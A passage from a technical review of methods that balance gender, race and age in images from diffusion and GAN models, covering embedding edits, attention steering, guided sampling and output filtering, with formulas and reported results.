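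−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Σ describes how the prompt embeddings vary, and B holds one combined embedding for each group. The first term favours directions in which prompts differ a lot, which presumably carry most of the prompts' meaning. The second term penalises directions that reveal the group, with weight λ. FairImagen then replaces each embedding E with PPᵀE, which discards everything outside the chosen directions.

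Projecting out the group signal doesn't balance the images by itself, because the generator must still depict a person from some group. FairImagen therefore adds back a random amount of a group's typical difference from the average embedding. In a comparison of noise types, this version had a gender fairness score of 0.455, where 1 is perfect balance. The score was 0.167 with random noise in no particular direction and 0.136 without the projection.

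Across 100 professions, the gender score rose from 0.167 to 0.560, roughly equivalent to moving from an 8:92 split to a 28:72 split. The race score rose from 0.193 to 0.389. FairImagen also kept medieval blacksmiths, popes and kings of France mostly male, while prompts that specified each gender in turn produced some women in these roles. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that FairImagen preserves the prompt's meaning. The edit could equally be too weak to overcome strong associations, in which case it would preserve strong stereotypes as well as historical facts.

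Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Intrinsic Fairness in Stable Diffusion*, tested whether Stable Diffusion already has the variety that debiasing tries to add. They generated images of the less common gender with explicit prompts such as "a female doctor", added noise to these images, and had the model denoise them with the neutral prompt "doctor". The resulting images showed the less common gender more often than images generated from ordinary random noise. The model can therefore produce female doctors from a neutral prompt, but does so from few ordinary starting points. The test may slightly overstate this ability, because a noised image can keep traces of the original face.

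If the prompt pulls most starting points towards the majority, weakening the prompt should help. Kim and colleagues did this in two ways, by lowering the guidance scale and by adding noise to the text embedding during the early steps. Both reduced the majority's share, but the images also matched the prompt less well. They therefore replaced the random disturbance with a directed one:

a = φ("female") − φ("")

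Here φ is the text encoder and "" is an empty prompt. For each image, the program picks "female" or "male" at random, adds the corresponding direction to the prompt's embedding, and alternates between the edited and original embeddings during denoising.

The effect of the edit depends on where in the prompt it is applied. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to a fixed length after a marker for the end of the text. When the researchers added the female direction at every position, most images showed women even if the prompt said "male". When they added it only from the end marker onwards, most images followed the prompt. With this weaker edit, the average distance from an equal split over eight professions fell from 0.403 to 0.171, or from roughly 10:90 to 33:67. Men rose from 22% to 47% of teachers, but only from 0.7% to 2.8% of nurses. The model's existing variety is evidently easier to bring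 out for some professions than for others.

### Steering cross-attention

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers. For each patch of the image, these layers compute a weight for every word in the prompt, which determines how much that word affects the patch. They then use the weights to sum the words' "value" vectors, which determine what each word contributes.

*DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) corrects the values by adding one fixed offset to the embedding of a single word, such as "doctor". To find the offset, Lee and Kim use least squares to calculate which change to the occupation word would make a neutral prompt's cross-attention outputs resemble those of a prompt that states the less common gender. They use only the first two denoising steps, which settle the image's coarse structure, and average the offsets for CEO, firefighter and driver. They then apply this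 average to other occupations. Reversing its sign changes women in the images to men.

On a scale from 0 (gender balance) to 1 (only one gender), the score for mechanics fell from 1.000 to 0.050 and the score for scientists from 0.783 to 0.067, but the score for hairdressers rose from 0.317 to 0.417. In a broader test on the SDXL model, the larger gender's average share fell from 83% to 62%.

The offset works in only one direction, so the user must know how biased the model was to begin with. If men make up a share m of the images, a reliable edit should change (m − 0.5)/m of the images of men to reach an even split. That is half for an all-male occupation, but only 38% for doctors, who were about 81% male. Changing half of the male doctors would leave about 40% men. Methods that assign a random gender to every image avoid this calculation, provided the images match the assigned gender.

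EquiSteer, by Gaintseva and colleagues, works in this way and edits the output of the cross-attention layers. For gender, its steering vectors come from 126 pairs of prompts that differ only in the people described. The pairs include contexts such as "on a beach" and "with kittens", so that the difference reflects gender more than any one scene. When a new prompt arrives, the program does the following:

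1. At the first denoising step, it measures how strongly one chosen layer's output points along each steering vector. If any value exceeds a threshold, it assumes that the prompt already states the attribute and makes no change.
2. Otherwise it picks a group at random.
3. At every step and layer, it removes the parts of the output h that lie along any of the attribute's steering vectors, then adds the chosen vector s: h_new = h − UUᵀh + αs.

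The columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the steering vectors. The formula has the same form as the one for GAN codes, but it can remove several directions at once. The strength α comes from prompts that state the attribute, so the edit should be about as strong as the effect of naming it.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, EquiSteer reduced the average distance from an equal gender split from 0.403 to 0.051, and 43% of the nurses it generated were men. Each of its three parts contributed. Removing the existing signal without the check in the first step reduced the gap for neutral prompts from 0.165 to 0.095, but it also reduced how often prompts that asked for a man produced one, from 88% to about 73%. Adding the check raised this to over 99%. Surprisingly, the check also improved results for neutral prompts, even though it can only switch the edit off.

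The check applies to the whole image, so when a prompt asks for a female doctor and a nurse, the nurse can go uncorrected. On prompts with several people or objects, EquiSteer reduced the gender gap by only 48% on the SANA model, compared with 79% on the standard prompt. Lee and Kim's method can handle such scenes because its edit targets a word. In their examples, it turned a doctor into a woman and a nurse into a man in the same picture without changing the layout.

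Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DebiasDiff*, a method later published as FairGen, instead learn the directions. They attach a small adapter to each cross-attention layer for every group. If the layer normally calculates Wx, it now calculates Wx + (q·x)p, where p and q are two learned vectors. The training needs no photographs or labels, because the original model supplies the target:

target = ε(g) + η(ε(d) − ε(g))

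Here ε(g) is the model's noise prediction for a neutral prompt such as "CEO", and ε(d) is its prediction for a group such as "female". The experiments use η = 1, so the neutral terms cancel and the target is the prediction for "female". An adapter that matched this target exactly would remove the concept of a CEO along with the bias. Presumably the adapter's small size and short training (1,000 steps) prevent this.

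During generation, the program randomly selects one adapter for each image and adds it to the layer's weights. DebiasDiff therefore counts as in-training debiasing, like LoRA, although its developers describe it as plug-and-play.

In Jiang and colleagues' test on 100 occupations with 100 images each, the method's gender FD fell from 0.424 to 0.003 and its race FD from 0.384 to 0.095. The gender figure is too low to be an average of separate scores for each occupation, since even an unbiased model would average about 0.06 by chance. Jiang and colleagues probably pooled the occupations before counting, which can make a large difference. In one test of EquiSteer with a different prompt and set of professions, Gaintseva and colleagues found a gender gap of 0.003 when they pooled the images but 0.180 when they averaged the gaps for each profession.

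### Finding features that carry an attribute

The methods above choose a direction and shift the model's internal representations along it. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* introduces DiffLens, which first looks for the parts of the model that produce the attribute. It works at the bottleneck, the middle layer of the noise-predicting network, where individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. DiffLens therefore uses a sparse autoencoder to represent their activity as a combination of a few active features out of 4,096 or 5,120.

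A small classifier F then estimates the probability of a group, such as "female", from the features s. DiffLens gives each feature sᵢ a score for its contribution to that estimate:

score = (sᵢ − sᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + a(s − s′))/∂sᵢ da

The list s′ is a baseline, such as all zeros. The integral adds up the classifier's sensitivity to one feature as all the features rise from the baseline to their actual values. DiffLens sums the scores over 1,000 images, selects the highest-scoring features and multiplies them by a factor β during generation. It sends only the resulting change back to the network, so small errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction don't spoil the rest of the image.

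On a model that generates faces without a prompt, the gender FD fell from 0.226 to 0.002. On Stable Diffusion, the average FD over four occupations fell from 0.564 to 0.046 for gender and from 0.752 to 0.049 for age, but only from 0.558 to 0.401 for race. The researchers acknowledge that some racial features are hard to identify precisely.

The search for features matters. Scoring raw neurons instead of the autoencoder's features gave a gender FD of 0.072 on the face model and worsened the FID from 33.38 to 41.68. With the autoencoder's features, the FID was 31.93. Choosing features only because they were highly active made the gender imbalance worse than no intervention (0.303).

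### What someone has to prepare

Like most prompt methods, editing a model's internals requires someone to name the attribute and its groups, but it usually takes other preparation too.

| Method | Place of the edit | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distribution shifting | GAN latent code | 50,000 generated images and an attribute classifier |
| FairImagen | Whole prompt embedding | Prompts labelled by group; settings tuned on 20 professions |
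| Text-condition perturbation | Embedding from the end marker onwards | The names of the groups |
| DebFilter | Embedding of one word | Paired prompts, the word's position and the original imbalance |
| EquiSteer | Cross-attention output | 126 prompt pairs for gender, 210 for each race or age group, and calibration prompts |
| DebiasDiff | Cross-attention weights | The names of the groups and a trained adapter for each |
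| DiffLens | Bottleneck features | 35,000 to 100,000 generated images, an autoencoder, a classifier and a factor β for each group |

Small choices in this preparation can skew the result. FairImagen's labelled prompts contained more men than women. As a result, in a test on firefighters, the point where the images changed from mostly male to mostly female was off-centre. DiffLens multiplies the features for Black people by 5 and those for Asian and Indian people by 1.5, and leaves those for white people unchanged. These factors suit one model's bias and would need adjusting for another model.

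### Is an attribute a separate direction?

All of this relies on an attribute having its own direction or features, so that editing them changes little else. This is a stronger assumption than the existence of a boundary. A flat boundary can separate male from female faces even if the groups also differ in age, hair or pose, and its normal will then point partly towards those differences.

If the cosine of the angle between the gender and age directions is ρ, moving a code by a distance d along one direction shifts its position along the other by ρd. In the earlier example, the code moved 2.6 units along the gender direction, from 0.4 to 3. If the cosine were 0.2, this edit would also shift the code by 0.52 along the age direction, even though it was meant to change only gender.

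Some evidence supports the assumption. Tan and colleagues found that the boundaries for their chosen attributes in StyleGAN2 were nearly perpendicular. Lee and Kim found that the change from a male to a female doctor closely resembled the change from a male to a female firefighter, so a gender direction can carry over between occupations.

When a method corrects several attributes together, their directions often interfere. When Jiang and colleagues corrected gender and race jointly, they had to add a penalty that forces the adapters for different attributes to be perpendicular. Without it, the FD was 0.143 instead of 0.047, and the images matched their prompts less well. With EquiSteer on SANA, the race gap fell by 78% when race was the only target but by 53% when gender, age and body type were also targets. The gender gap, however, fell further with all four targets than with gender alone.

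Fu and colleagues found that projecting out gender and then race raised the gender fairness score only from the uncorrected model's 0.076 to 0.106. Each projection also discarded information needed to generate the images. Treating each combination, such as "Asian female", as its own group and projecting once raised the score to 0.429, but even this joint edit changed the background and style of their CEO images.

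Editing one attribute can also change other parts of the image. Without its added noise, FairImagen turned a bearded firefighter into a clean-shaven and oddly neutral man. Lee and Kim's age edit changed clothes as well as hair and wrinkles. DiffLens found a "side pose" feature that affects both gender and age, because the model often draws older men from the side. Scaling that feature to correct gender bias would therefore also affect age and the angle of the portrait.

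Some of these changes are reasonable. Beards are part of how people perceive gender, and Lee and Kim regard the change of clothes as natural. But an edit that always gives older people old-fashioned clothes balances the ages by adding a stereotype, and counting young and old faces won't reveal that stereotype.

Standard quality scores won't reliably detect it either. Gaintseva and colleagues generated 30,000 images from general captions and found that EquiSteer barely changed image quality or how well the images matched the text. That is good evidence against broad damage, but these averages could stay the same even if every doctor changed from male to female also became younger. DiffLens compares images before and after the edit, which is more direct. But the similarity score should fall somewhat whenever the person's gender changes, so it doesn't separate intended changes from unintended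 ones.

A better check would also label the other attributes and compare them within each group. Tan and colleagues' score includes such a comparison, weighted at one tenth. Their total score for age and glasses was 0.0079, so the unweighted disturbance to the other attributes was at most 0.079. This is encouraging, but it covers only the attributes they had classifiers for, which did not include pose or clothing.

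## How can image sampling be steered towards a target balance?

The edits described so far shift a model's internal values along directions computed in advance. Steering instead computes a new adjustment at each denoising step from the current state of the image, so it can target the images that need changing. This is difficult because a diffusion model determines attributes such as gender early, when the image is still mostly noise and hard to classify.

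### Why a plain model follows the majority

A noisy image is x = x₀ + σε, where x₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise and σ is the noise strength. The sampler removes noise by moving x in the direction in which its log-probability rises fastest, called the score and written ∇ log p(x). The score also gives an estimate of the clean image, x̂₀ = x + σ² · ∇ log p(x).

If the model's images fall into groups, such as men and women, the probability of a noisy image is a sum over the groups a:

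p(x) = Σₐ p(a) · p(x | a)

Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

∇ log p(x) = Σₐ [p(a) · p(x | a) / p(x)] · ∇ log p(x | a) = Σₐ p(a | x) · ∇ log p(x | a)

The last step applies Bayes' rule, which gives the overall score as an average of the groups' own scores, each weighted by the probability that this noisy image comes from that group.

In a toy model, each image is a single number, −1 for a minority that makes up 10% of the data and +1 for everyone else. At a noise strength of 10, even a noisy value of −10 has only a 12% chance of coming from the minority. The estimate of the finished image is 0.12 · (−1) + 0.88 · 1 = 0.76, so the sampler moves towards the majority. At a noise strength of 0.5, a value of −1 has a 99.7% chance of coming from the minority, and the sampler finishes it as a minority image. If the scores are exact and the sampler adds no further noise, the lowest tenth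 of the starting values end at −1 and the rest end at +1, so the samples reproduce the imbalance in the data.

Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh (2026), in *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance*, use the same decomposition to explain bias, but they write the weights as p(a), the groups' shares of the whole population. Those weights are correct only for pure noise. If they stayed at 0.1 and 0.9 throughout sampling, two equally wide bell-shaped groups centred on −1 and +1 would merge into a single hump at 0.8, and the sampler would reproduce neither group. Their experiment still supports the general explanation. They trained a small diffusion model on two clusters mixed 10:90 and estimated weights close to those proportions, at 0.12 and 0.88.

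### Adding a push in time

To steer the sampler, one chooses a function f that is large for the images one wants and a weight w, and samples from p(x) · e^(w·f(x)) instead of p(x). Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the new score is

∇ log p(x) + w · ∇f(x)

and the estimate of the finished image shifts by w · σ² · ∇f(x). The classic choice for f is log p(a | x), where a classifier supplies the probability of the desired group. With w = 1, Bayes' rule makes the sum equal to ∇ log p(x | a), the score of that group alone. In the toy model, the shift at x = −10 is −1.76, which moves the estimate from 0.76 to exactly −1.

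This works because the toy classifier is perfect at every noise level. Real classifiers usually learn from sharp photographs, but an early estimate of a face is a blurred average of many possible faces. This average is like the 0.76 in the toy model, a value that no finished image has.

Waiting until the image is clearer before steering it causes other problems. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues sorted generated images of women into four equal groups by distance from a gender classifier's boundary, and steered them all towards "male". The group nearest the boundary changed easily and had an FID of 57.73 against photographs of men. The other three had FIDs 18% to 31% worse, and the faces farthest from the boundary came out distorted. The paper attributes this to the classifier becoming useful only after some facial features have formed, which late steering then has to undo.

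Many methods therefore detect the attribute from activations in the network's bottleneck, the layer that DiffLens edits, because these activations carry usable information earlier in sampling. Parihar and colleagues found that a linear classifier on these activations was more accurate than an image classifier trained on the same 2,000 examples.

The bottleneck helps more with some attributes than with others. *Debias Anything* tests a small face generator that gives glasses to only about 7% of its faces. At the strongest setting, a push based on the bottleneck reduced the FD for glasses from 0.614 to 0.156, while a push based on the blurred estimate reduced it only to 0.489. For gender, which was already nearly balanced, both brought the FD almost to zero.

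### Choosing which images to push

If eight of ten faces are women and the target is five, a program has to decide which three to change. Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, introduced, leaves this to chance. It adds a term to the ordinary prompt guidance:

ε_fair = ε_guided + γ

The term γ pushes the image towards one concept and away from another, for example towards "female person" and away from "male person". For each image, a random draw decides whether to use this direction or its reverse, and the odds of the draw set the target distribution. A lookup table lists the prompts that need correcting. The text-to-image model supplies the noise predictions for both phrases, so the method needs no classifier and avoids the problem of blurred images. However, it works only with models that accept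 text.

Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images for each of about 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They counted an occupation as fair if women made up 46% to 54% of its images. They split the occupations by whether women or men were more common in the training images. Fair Diffusion brought the median of each set inside the band. Some occupations stayed outside it, but not necessarily because steering failed. Even if every image were equally likely to show a woman or a man, nearly one occupation in five would miss the band by chance. "Dishwasher" was a special case because the word also names a machine.

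A random draw takes no account of how an image is developing, so it may select a face that already looks strongly female and push it towards "male". Parihar and colleagues avoid this by setting a target for the batch and leaving individual images free. Their predictor, a linear layer on the bottleneck, learns from labels that existing attribute classifiers supply. At each step it estimates every image's group probabilities and averages them into predicted shares p̂. The method then changes the activations h to reduce the distance L between these shares and the target q:

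h_new = h − η · ∇L(p̂, q)

The strength η is the same for the whole batch, but the gradient differs between images. If the predictor gives an image a probability p of being female, a small change in that image's underlying score changes the batch average in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an image at 50% and 0.0099 for one at 99%, so the first is pushed about 25 times as strongly. In Parihar and colleagues' test, 38% of the faces that changed gender came from the quarter nearest the boundary, compared with 25% under random selection. The farthest quarter still accounted for 19%, so the tendency to change easy cases was moderate.

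A batch average can also be misleading. Four androgynous faces, each with a 0.5 probability of being male, match a 50:50 target even though none is clearly a man or a woman. Tiwary and colleagues report visible artefacts with this method and worse performance in small batches, which they attribute to poor estimates of the shares.

Their alternative, Score Guidance, gives every image an explicit destination:

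1. At a chosen early step, estimate all the finished images in the batch.
2. For an equal split, assign the half that best matches the first group to that group, and the rest to the other.
3. During a fixed window of later steps, push each image towards its assigned group.

The text version measures the match by the CLIP similarity between the estimated image and a phrase such as "a male person". The other version uses eight example pictures per group. It runs the sampler backwards on each picture to find how that picture would look at every noise level, then averages the corresponding estimates into an "anchor" for the group. If an image's estimate is more than a distance r from its anchor, the method moves the estimate closer, to distance r.

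Tiwary and colleagues prove that the average generated image will then lie within r of the group's true average. This bound doesn't guarantee variety, since identical copies of one average-looking face would satisfy it. It also applies to changes made directly to the image estimate, whereas the experiments change the bottleneck.

Unequal targets were harder to reach. With example pictures and a target of 20% women, the FD fell from 0.478 to 0.093, which left the shares about 7 percentage points from the target. With a target of 10% white and 90% Black faces, the FD fell from 0.734 to 0.251, which left them about 18 points away.

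### Balancing groups that nobody named

The methods above all need someone to specify the groups. SelfDebias, introduced by Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, finds them by clustering instead. It generates 2,000 images from a prompt and trains a small network to predict each finished image's CLIP embedding from the bottleneck activations. It then clusters the predictions and splits large clusters into finer ones. During later sampling, it estimates how a batch is spread over the clusters and pushes the batch towards a target spread, much as *Balancing Act* does with named groups.

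Grouping the faces into two clusters separated them by gender without any labels. The gender FD fell from 0.317 to 0.009, and the FID improved slightly from 72.37 to 70.52. Finer clusters reduced the race FD from 0.387 to 0.237 and the age FD from 0.488 to 0.272, but the FID rose to 87.08. Some of these clusters were easy to recognise, such as one with mostly Asian faces, while others were mixed. Vardhana and colleagues acknowledge that clusters may not match human categories.

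The target also depends on how the program happens to divide the images, so it can be a ratio that nobody chose. A cluster that has been split d times gets a weight of 1/(d + 1). Suppose the cluster of women stays whole, while the cluster of men splits in two and one half splits again. The weights are 1 for the women and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3 for the men, so the target becomes 46% women and 54% men.

SelfDebias can still be useful when no list of attributes exists. Vardhana and colleagues tested it on the prompt "a peaceful moment", for which Stable Diffusion drew scenes without people in 20 of 32 images. SelfDebias reduced this to 16, but 32 images are too few to establish much. It is also unclear why half of peaceful scenes should contain people, since clustering can detect an imbalance but can't determine whether it is unfair.

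### Sentences, quotas and rare images

*Debias Anything* (2026) combines named groups with an adapter, a network that sits beside the frozen generator and needs no attribute labels. During training, the generator processes a clean image with added noise, and the adapter learns to predict the clean image's embedding from the generator's activations. The embeddings come from SigLIP 2, an encoder of the same kind as CLIP. Since many clean images could produce the same noisy image, the adapter learns the average of their embeddings, which loses less information about an attribute than embedding one blurred average picture. The adapter must be trained once for each generator and then works for any attribute the encoder can represent.

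A user introduces an attribute by writing sentences. For two groups, the direction is the difference between the embeddings of, say, "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", scaled to length 1. For more groups, each sentence has its own direction, measured from a neutral sentence such as "a photo of a person":

Δₖ = (T(tₖ) − T(t₀)) / ‖T(tₖ) − T(t₀)‖

Here T is the text encoder, tₖ is the sentence describing group k, and t₀ is the neutral sentence. An image's score for group k is m · Δₖ, where m is the embedding the adapter predicts. The exact wording of the sentences seems to matter little. In one demonstration, each of five pairs of sentences about gender turned the same two of six faces into men.

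The target distribution then becomes a set of quotas, and the method looks for the assignment with the highest total score. Take four images and a quota of two women and two men, with these invented similarities:

| Image | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.18 | +0.09 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.09 |

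Three of the four images lean female. With two groups, ranking the images by the difference gives the best assignment, which here makes B and C the women and A and D the men. The total is 0.09 + 0.06 − 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.22, the highest of the six possible assignments. Only A, which leans slightly female, is assigned to the group it doesn't lean towards.

The text version of Score Guidance can choose a worse assignment because it ranks images only by their similarity to the first description. If "woman" came first, it would assign A and B to "woman" and C to "man", for a total of 0.14. Score Guidance also makes the assignment only once, while *Debias Anything* repeats it at every guided step. With three or more groups, the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every combination.

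Each image is then pushed towards its own group:

x̂₀_new = x̂₀ + σ² · ∇(w_fair · f_fair + w_div · f_div)

The fairness term f_fair is the total score of the assignment. The diversity term f_div counteracts the tendency of guidance to make images more alike. To calculate it, the program adds noise to the estimated image, denoises it again and compares the predicted embeddings before and after:

f_div = 1 − m_before · m_after

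Denoising tends to pull an image towards the model's most typical outputs. A typical face hardly changes, while an unusual one changes more, so increasing f_div favours unusual faces.

### Results on celebrity faces

*Debias Anything* mainly tested its method on a generator trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity portraits. It compared the method with *Balancing Act* and the example-picture version of Score Guidance, generating 10,000 images for each attribute with an equal split as the target. The "quality" row uses a weaker push and the "fairness" row a stronger one, and both include the diversity term.

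| Method | Gender FD | Race FD | Glasses FD | Gender FID | Race FID | Glasses FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 0.257 | 0.606 | 0.666 | 54.9 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| *Balancing Act* | 0.043 | 0.182 | 0.187 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 |
| Score Guidance | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.075 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 66.8 |
| *Debias Anything*, quality | 0.050 | 0.147 | 0.184 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 45.2 |
| *Debias Anything*, fairness | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.065 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 59.8 |

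The stronger setting raised the share of faces with glasses from about 3% to 45%. At the weaker setting, *Debias Anything* closely matched *Balancing Act* on gender and race and had a clearly better FID on glasses, even though *Balancing Act* used a predictor trained with attribute labels. At the stronger setting, its images were about as balanced as Score Guidance's, with an FID 7 to 15 points lower. The reference photographs were balanced, so part of any improvement in FID comes from correcting the proportions.

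The comparison with Score Guidance needs caution. *Debias Anything* tuned the strength of its own method separately for each attribute, but ran Score Guidance with its gender settings throughout. Tiwary and colleagues report much better FIDs for the same version of Score Guidance (34.61 for gender, 39.77 for race and 48.80 for glasses). *Debias Anything* suggests that a different set of reference photographs may explain the gap. However, the two papers report similar gender FIDs for the uncorrected model, 54.59 and 54.9, so different photographs can explain the gap only if Tiwary and colleagues used different sets for their baseline and their own results.

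The papers report different values even for the starting imbalance. Tiwary and colleagues give the uncorrected model an FD of 0.251 for glasses, against 0.666 in the table. They average the classifier's probabilities, whereas *Debias Anything* counts the classifier's yes-or-no decisions and, for gender and glasses, corrects for known errors. That may account for some of the difference, which is large for two measurements of the same generator.

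Steering also works less well for images the model almost never produces. Guidance multiplies an image's original probability p(x), so if p(x) is close to zero, moderate guidance leaves it small. Stable Diffusion draws nurses almost exclusively as women. *Debias Anything* brought the share of women to 51% for doctors, but only down to 71% for nurses.

### Switching the attribute partway

*Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes attribute switching, which uses neither a classifier nor an added push. It needs a model that accepts the sensitive attribute as a condition, for example through the words "man" and "woman". The sampler starts with one value of the attribute, s₀, and changes to the other, s₁, at a switching time τ. The coarse features of the image form under s₀ and the details under s₁.

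The theorem behind the method compares the pulls of the two conditions. Sampling runs from time T down to 0, and g(t) describes how strongly noise enters at time t in the model's noising process. Define

D(t) = g(t)² · [∇ log pₜ(x | s₀) − ∇ log pₜ(x | s₁)]

The theorem states that if

∫₀^τ D(t) dt = ∫_τ^T D(t) dt

then the distribution of the generated images is independent of the sensitive attribute, or p(x̂ | S = s₀) = p(x̂ | S = s₁). In other words, nobody could tell from an image which attribute value it was generated under.

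This guarantees independence but does not set a target share. A generator that drew 90% men under both conditions would satisfy it. The results show a milder imbalance. A classifier trained on real data made errors on 62.6% of the images from one group and 38.9% of those from the other. The average, 50.7%, is about what guessing would produce, compared with 15.1% for ordinary sampling. But the classifier assigned about 63% of the first group's images and 61% of the second's to the second group, so the images were almost independent of the attribute but still unevenly split.

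The condition is also hard to meet exactly, because D(t) has a separate component for every pixel and one switching time generally can't balance them all. Choi and colleagues therefore sample one batch, add up the differences over the steps and choose the time with the smallest mismatch. For a model of Black and white faces, this was step 640 of 1,000, close to the point at which a classifier trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones. Attribute switching seems better suited to making training data in which the attribute is undetectable than to showing users equal numbers of men and women.

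### The loss of variety

Strong guidance can balance the groups while making the people within each group look more alike. With f = log p(a | x), the sampler draws from p(x) · p(a | x)^w. Suppose two pictures of women are equally likely under p(x), but a classifier labels one female with a probability of 0.99 and the other with a probability of 0.60. The second picture appears 61% as often as the first at w = 1, and less than 1% as often at w = 10. Women with short hair or strong jaws could disappear from the samples in this way even as the share of women reaches its target.

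In a related example from *Debias Anything*, the fairness push turned three of six women into men and made the faces sharper, but every face then looked straight at the camera. Adding the diversity term made one woman look older and turned one man's head to the side.

The diversity term's measured benefit is modest. On the CelebA-HQ model, it improved FID at the weaker setting by 2.0 points for gender, 1.5 for race and 0.2 for glasses. At the stronger setting, where the loss of variety should be greatest, the improvements were 0.7, 0.2 and zero. On a smaller face model, the term raised the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains, from 6.26 to 6.43 for gender and from 6.62 to 6.91 for glasses. These comparisons are with the fairness push alone, so they don't measure how much of the unguided model's variety the term restored.

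Rewarding unusual images too strongly can also reduce image quality. The developers tested an older diversity term alone on the smaller model. At its highest strength, the outputs were closest to a set of rare photographs by one distance score. However, precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, fell from 0.97 to 0.77, and artefacts became visible.

Tiwary and colleagues report that Score Guidance needs no separate repair. They measured how much images varied within clusters using LPIPS, where a higher score means more variety. The unguided model scored 0.61, *Balancing Act* 0.57, and Score Guidance 0.64 with eight example pictures or 0.66 with text. Score Guidance's result depended heavily on the number of examples, falling to 0.15 with one picture per group and rising to 0.74 with 50. However, distorted faces also look different from one another, so a higher score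 isn't always a good sign, particularly given the poor FIDs in the *Debias Anything* rerun.

The remaining option is to steer less strongly and accept some imbalance. *Debias Anything* varied the steering strength on the smaller model and found that the FID for glasses was near its best, at 11.6, when about 27% of the faces wore them. Raising the share to 39% increased the FID to 21.2 and shifted the gender split from roughly 57:43 to 74:26, although gender was not a target.

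## Can filtering the outputs hit a target exactly?

Steering requires access to a model's internals, and strong steering can make the people within each group look more alike. Filtering avoids both problems. A program generates more outputs than the user needs, labels each one with an attribute classifier, and returns a subset with the right balance. This works with any model that accepts repeated queries, including closed commercial ones, but the user also pays for the discarded outputs.

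The oldest version, rejection sampling, requires knowing how often the model produces each group. Let pᵢ be group i's share of the model's outputs and qᵢ its target share. The program keeps an output from group i with a probability proportional to qᵢ/pᵢ, scaled so that it always keeps outputs from the most under-represented group. Suppose 5% of a model's images show women, the rest show men, and the target is 50:50. The program keeps every image of a woman and one in 19 images of men. The kept images of each group then make up 5% of all generated images, so the program keeps one image in ten and the split is exactly even.

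Users seldom know these rates, and estimation errors carry over to the output. If a small pilot test put the share of women at 10%, the program would keep one man in nine and return only 32% women. A larger pilot reduces the error but takes more calls. Jiang and colleagues, who ran the headshot prompting tests on HiDream, also simulated this approach for 100 outputs from eight groups. With the most careful pilot, the output matched the target almost perfectly but took 242 calls per returned output.

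### Drawing the attributes first

Their own method, the random demand coupon collector, needs no estimate of the rates. The name comes from a classic puzzle about how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of coupons. To return four images with a 50:50 target, the program does the following:

1. It draws a list of four attributes from the target distribution, for example woman, man, woman, woman.
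2. It queries the model and labels the images until it has at least three women and one man.
3. It picks three of the women and one of the men at random and discards the rest.

The returned labels follow the target distribution exactly because the program draws its list of labels from that distribution and always delivers the list it drew. The rates at which the model produces each label affect only how long the program takes.

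"Exactly" refers to probabilities here, so a batch of 50 images will often contain 27 women and 23 men. A user who wants 25 of each every time can have the program draw only lists with that composition, in random order. The theorem covers this case because it allows any target distribution over whole lists.

For a single output, the average number of calls is

Σ qᵢ / pᵢ

In the example, this is 0.5/0.05 + 0.5/0.95, or about 10.5. Half the time the target is a woman, which takes 20 calls on average, and half the time it is a man, which almost always takes one. Collecting one of each before tossing the coin would take about 20 calls on average. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a single output, no exact method that works without knowing the rates can use fewer calls on average. Rejection sampling with known rates takes 10, so not knowing them adds only about half a call here.

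An exact method must return an average of m · qᵢ members of group i in a batch of m outputs, and each call produces one with probability pᵢ. It therefore needs at least m · qᵢ/pᵢ calls on average for every group, so the group with the largest qᵢ/pᵢ sets the minimum. In the example, the minimum is 10 calls per image, even for a method that knows the rates. The coupon collector approaches this minimum as the batch grows, because the number of extra calls it makes grows only with the square root of m.

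### Why exactness has no maximum cost

These are averages, and a single run can take much longer. Filtering can't hit the target exactly with any fixed limit on calls, because any number of images in a row could all show men. With a limit of 20 calls, all the images show men in 36% of runs of the example, and the program then has no image of a woman to return.

It could try to compensate by returning a woman in 78% of the remaining runs, but this would bring the overall share to 50% only if the model shows women 5% of the time. If the true rate were 10%, the same rule would return 68% women. Jiang and colleagues prove that any method with a fixed limit and no knowledge of the rates misses the target for almost every possible set of rates.

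A limit can still work well in practice. Their capped version stops at the limit and, if it can't supply its original list, draws another from the target distribution restricted to lists it can supply. For one image in the running example, the results are:

| Limit on calls | Women returned | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 32% | 6.9 |
| 50 | 46% | 9.8 |
| 100 | 49.7% | 10.5 |
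| None | 50% | 10.5 |

Even unlimited calls don't help if the model never produces a group. For example, HiDream's plain-prompt headshots were missing 13 groups, so a filter applied to them could not have returned anyone from those groups. If a group is very rare, filtering can work but takes many calls. In the group-photo experiment, Qwen-Image-2512 produced one of the eight permitted compositions only once in 1,000 images. To give that composition its target share of one eighth, an exact method would need about 125 calls per returned photo, although this estimate is very rough because it is based on one image.

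### Trading accuracy for calls

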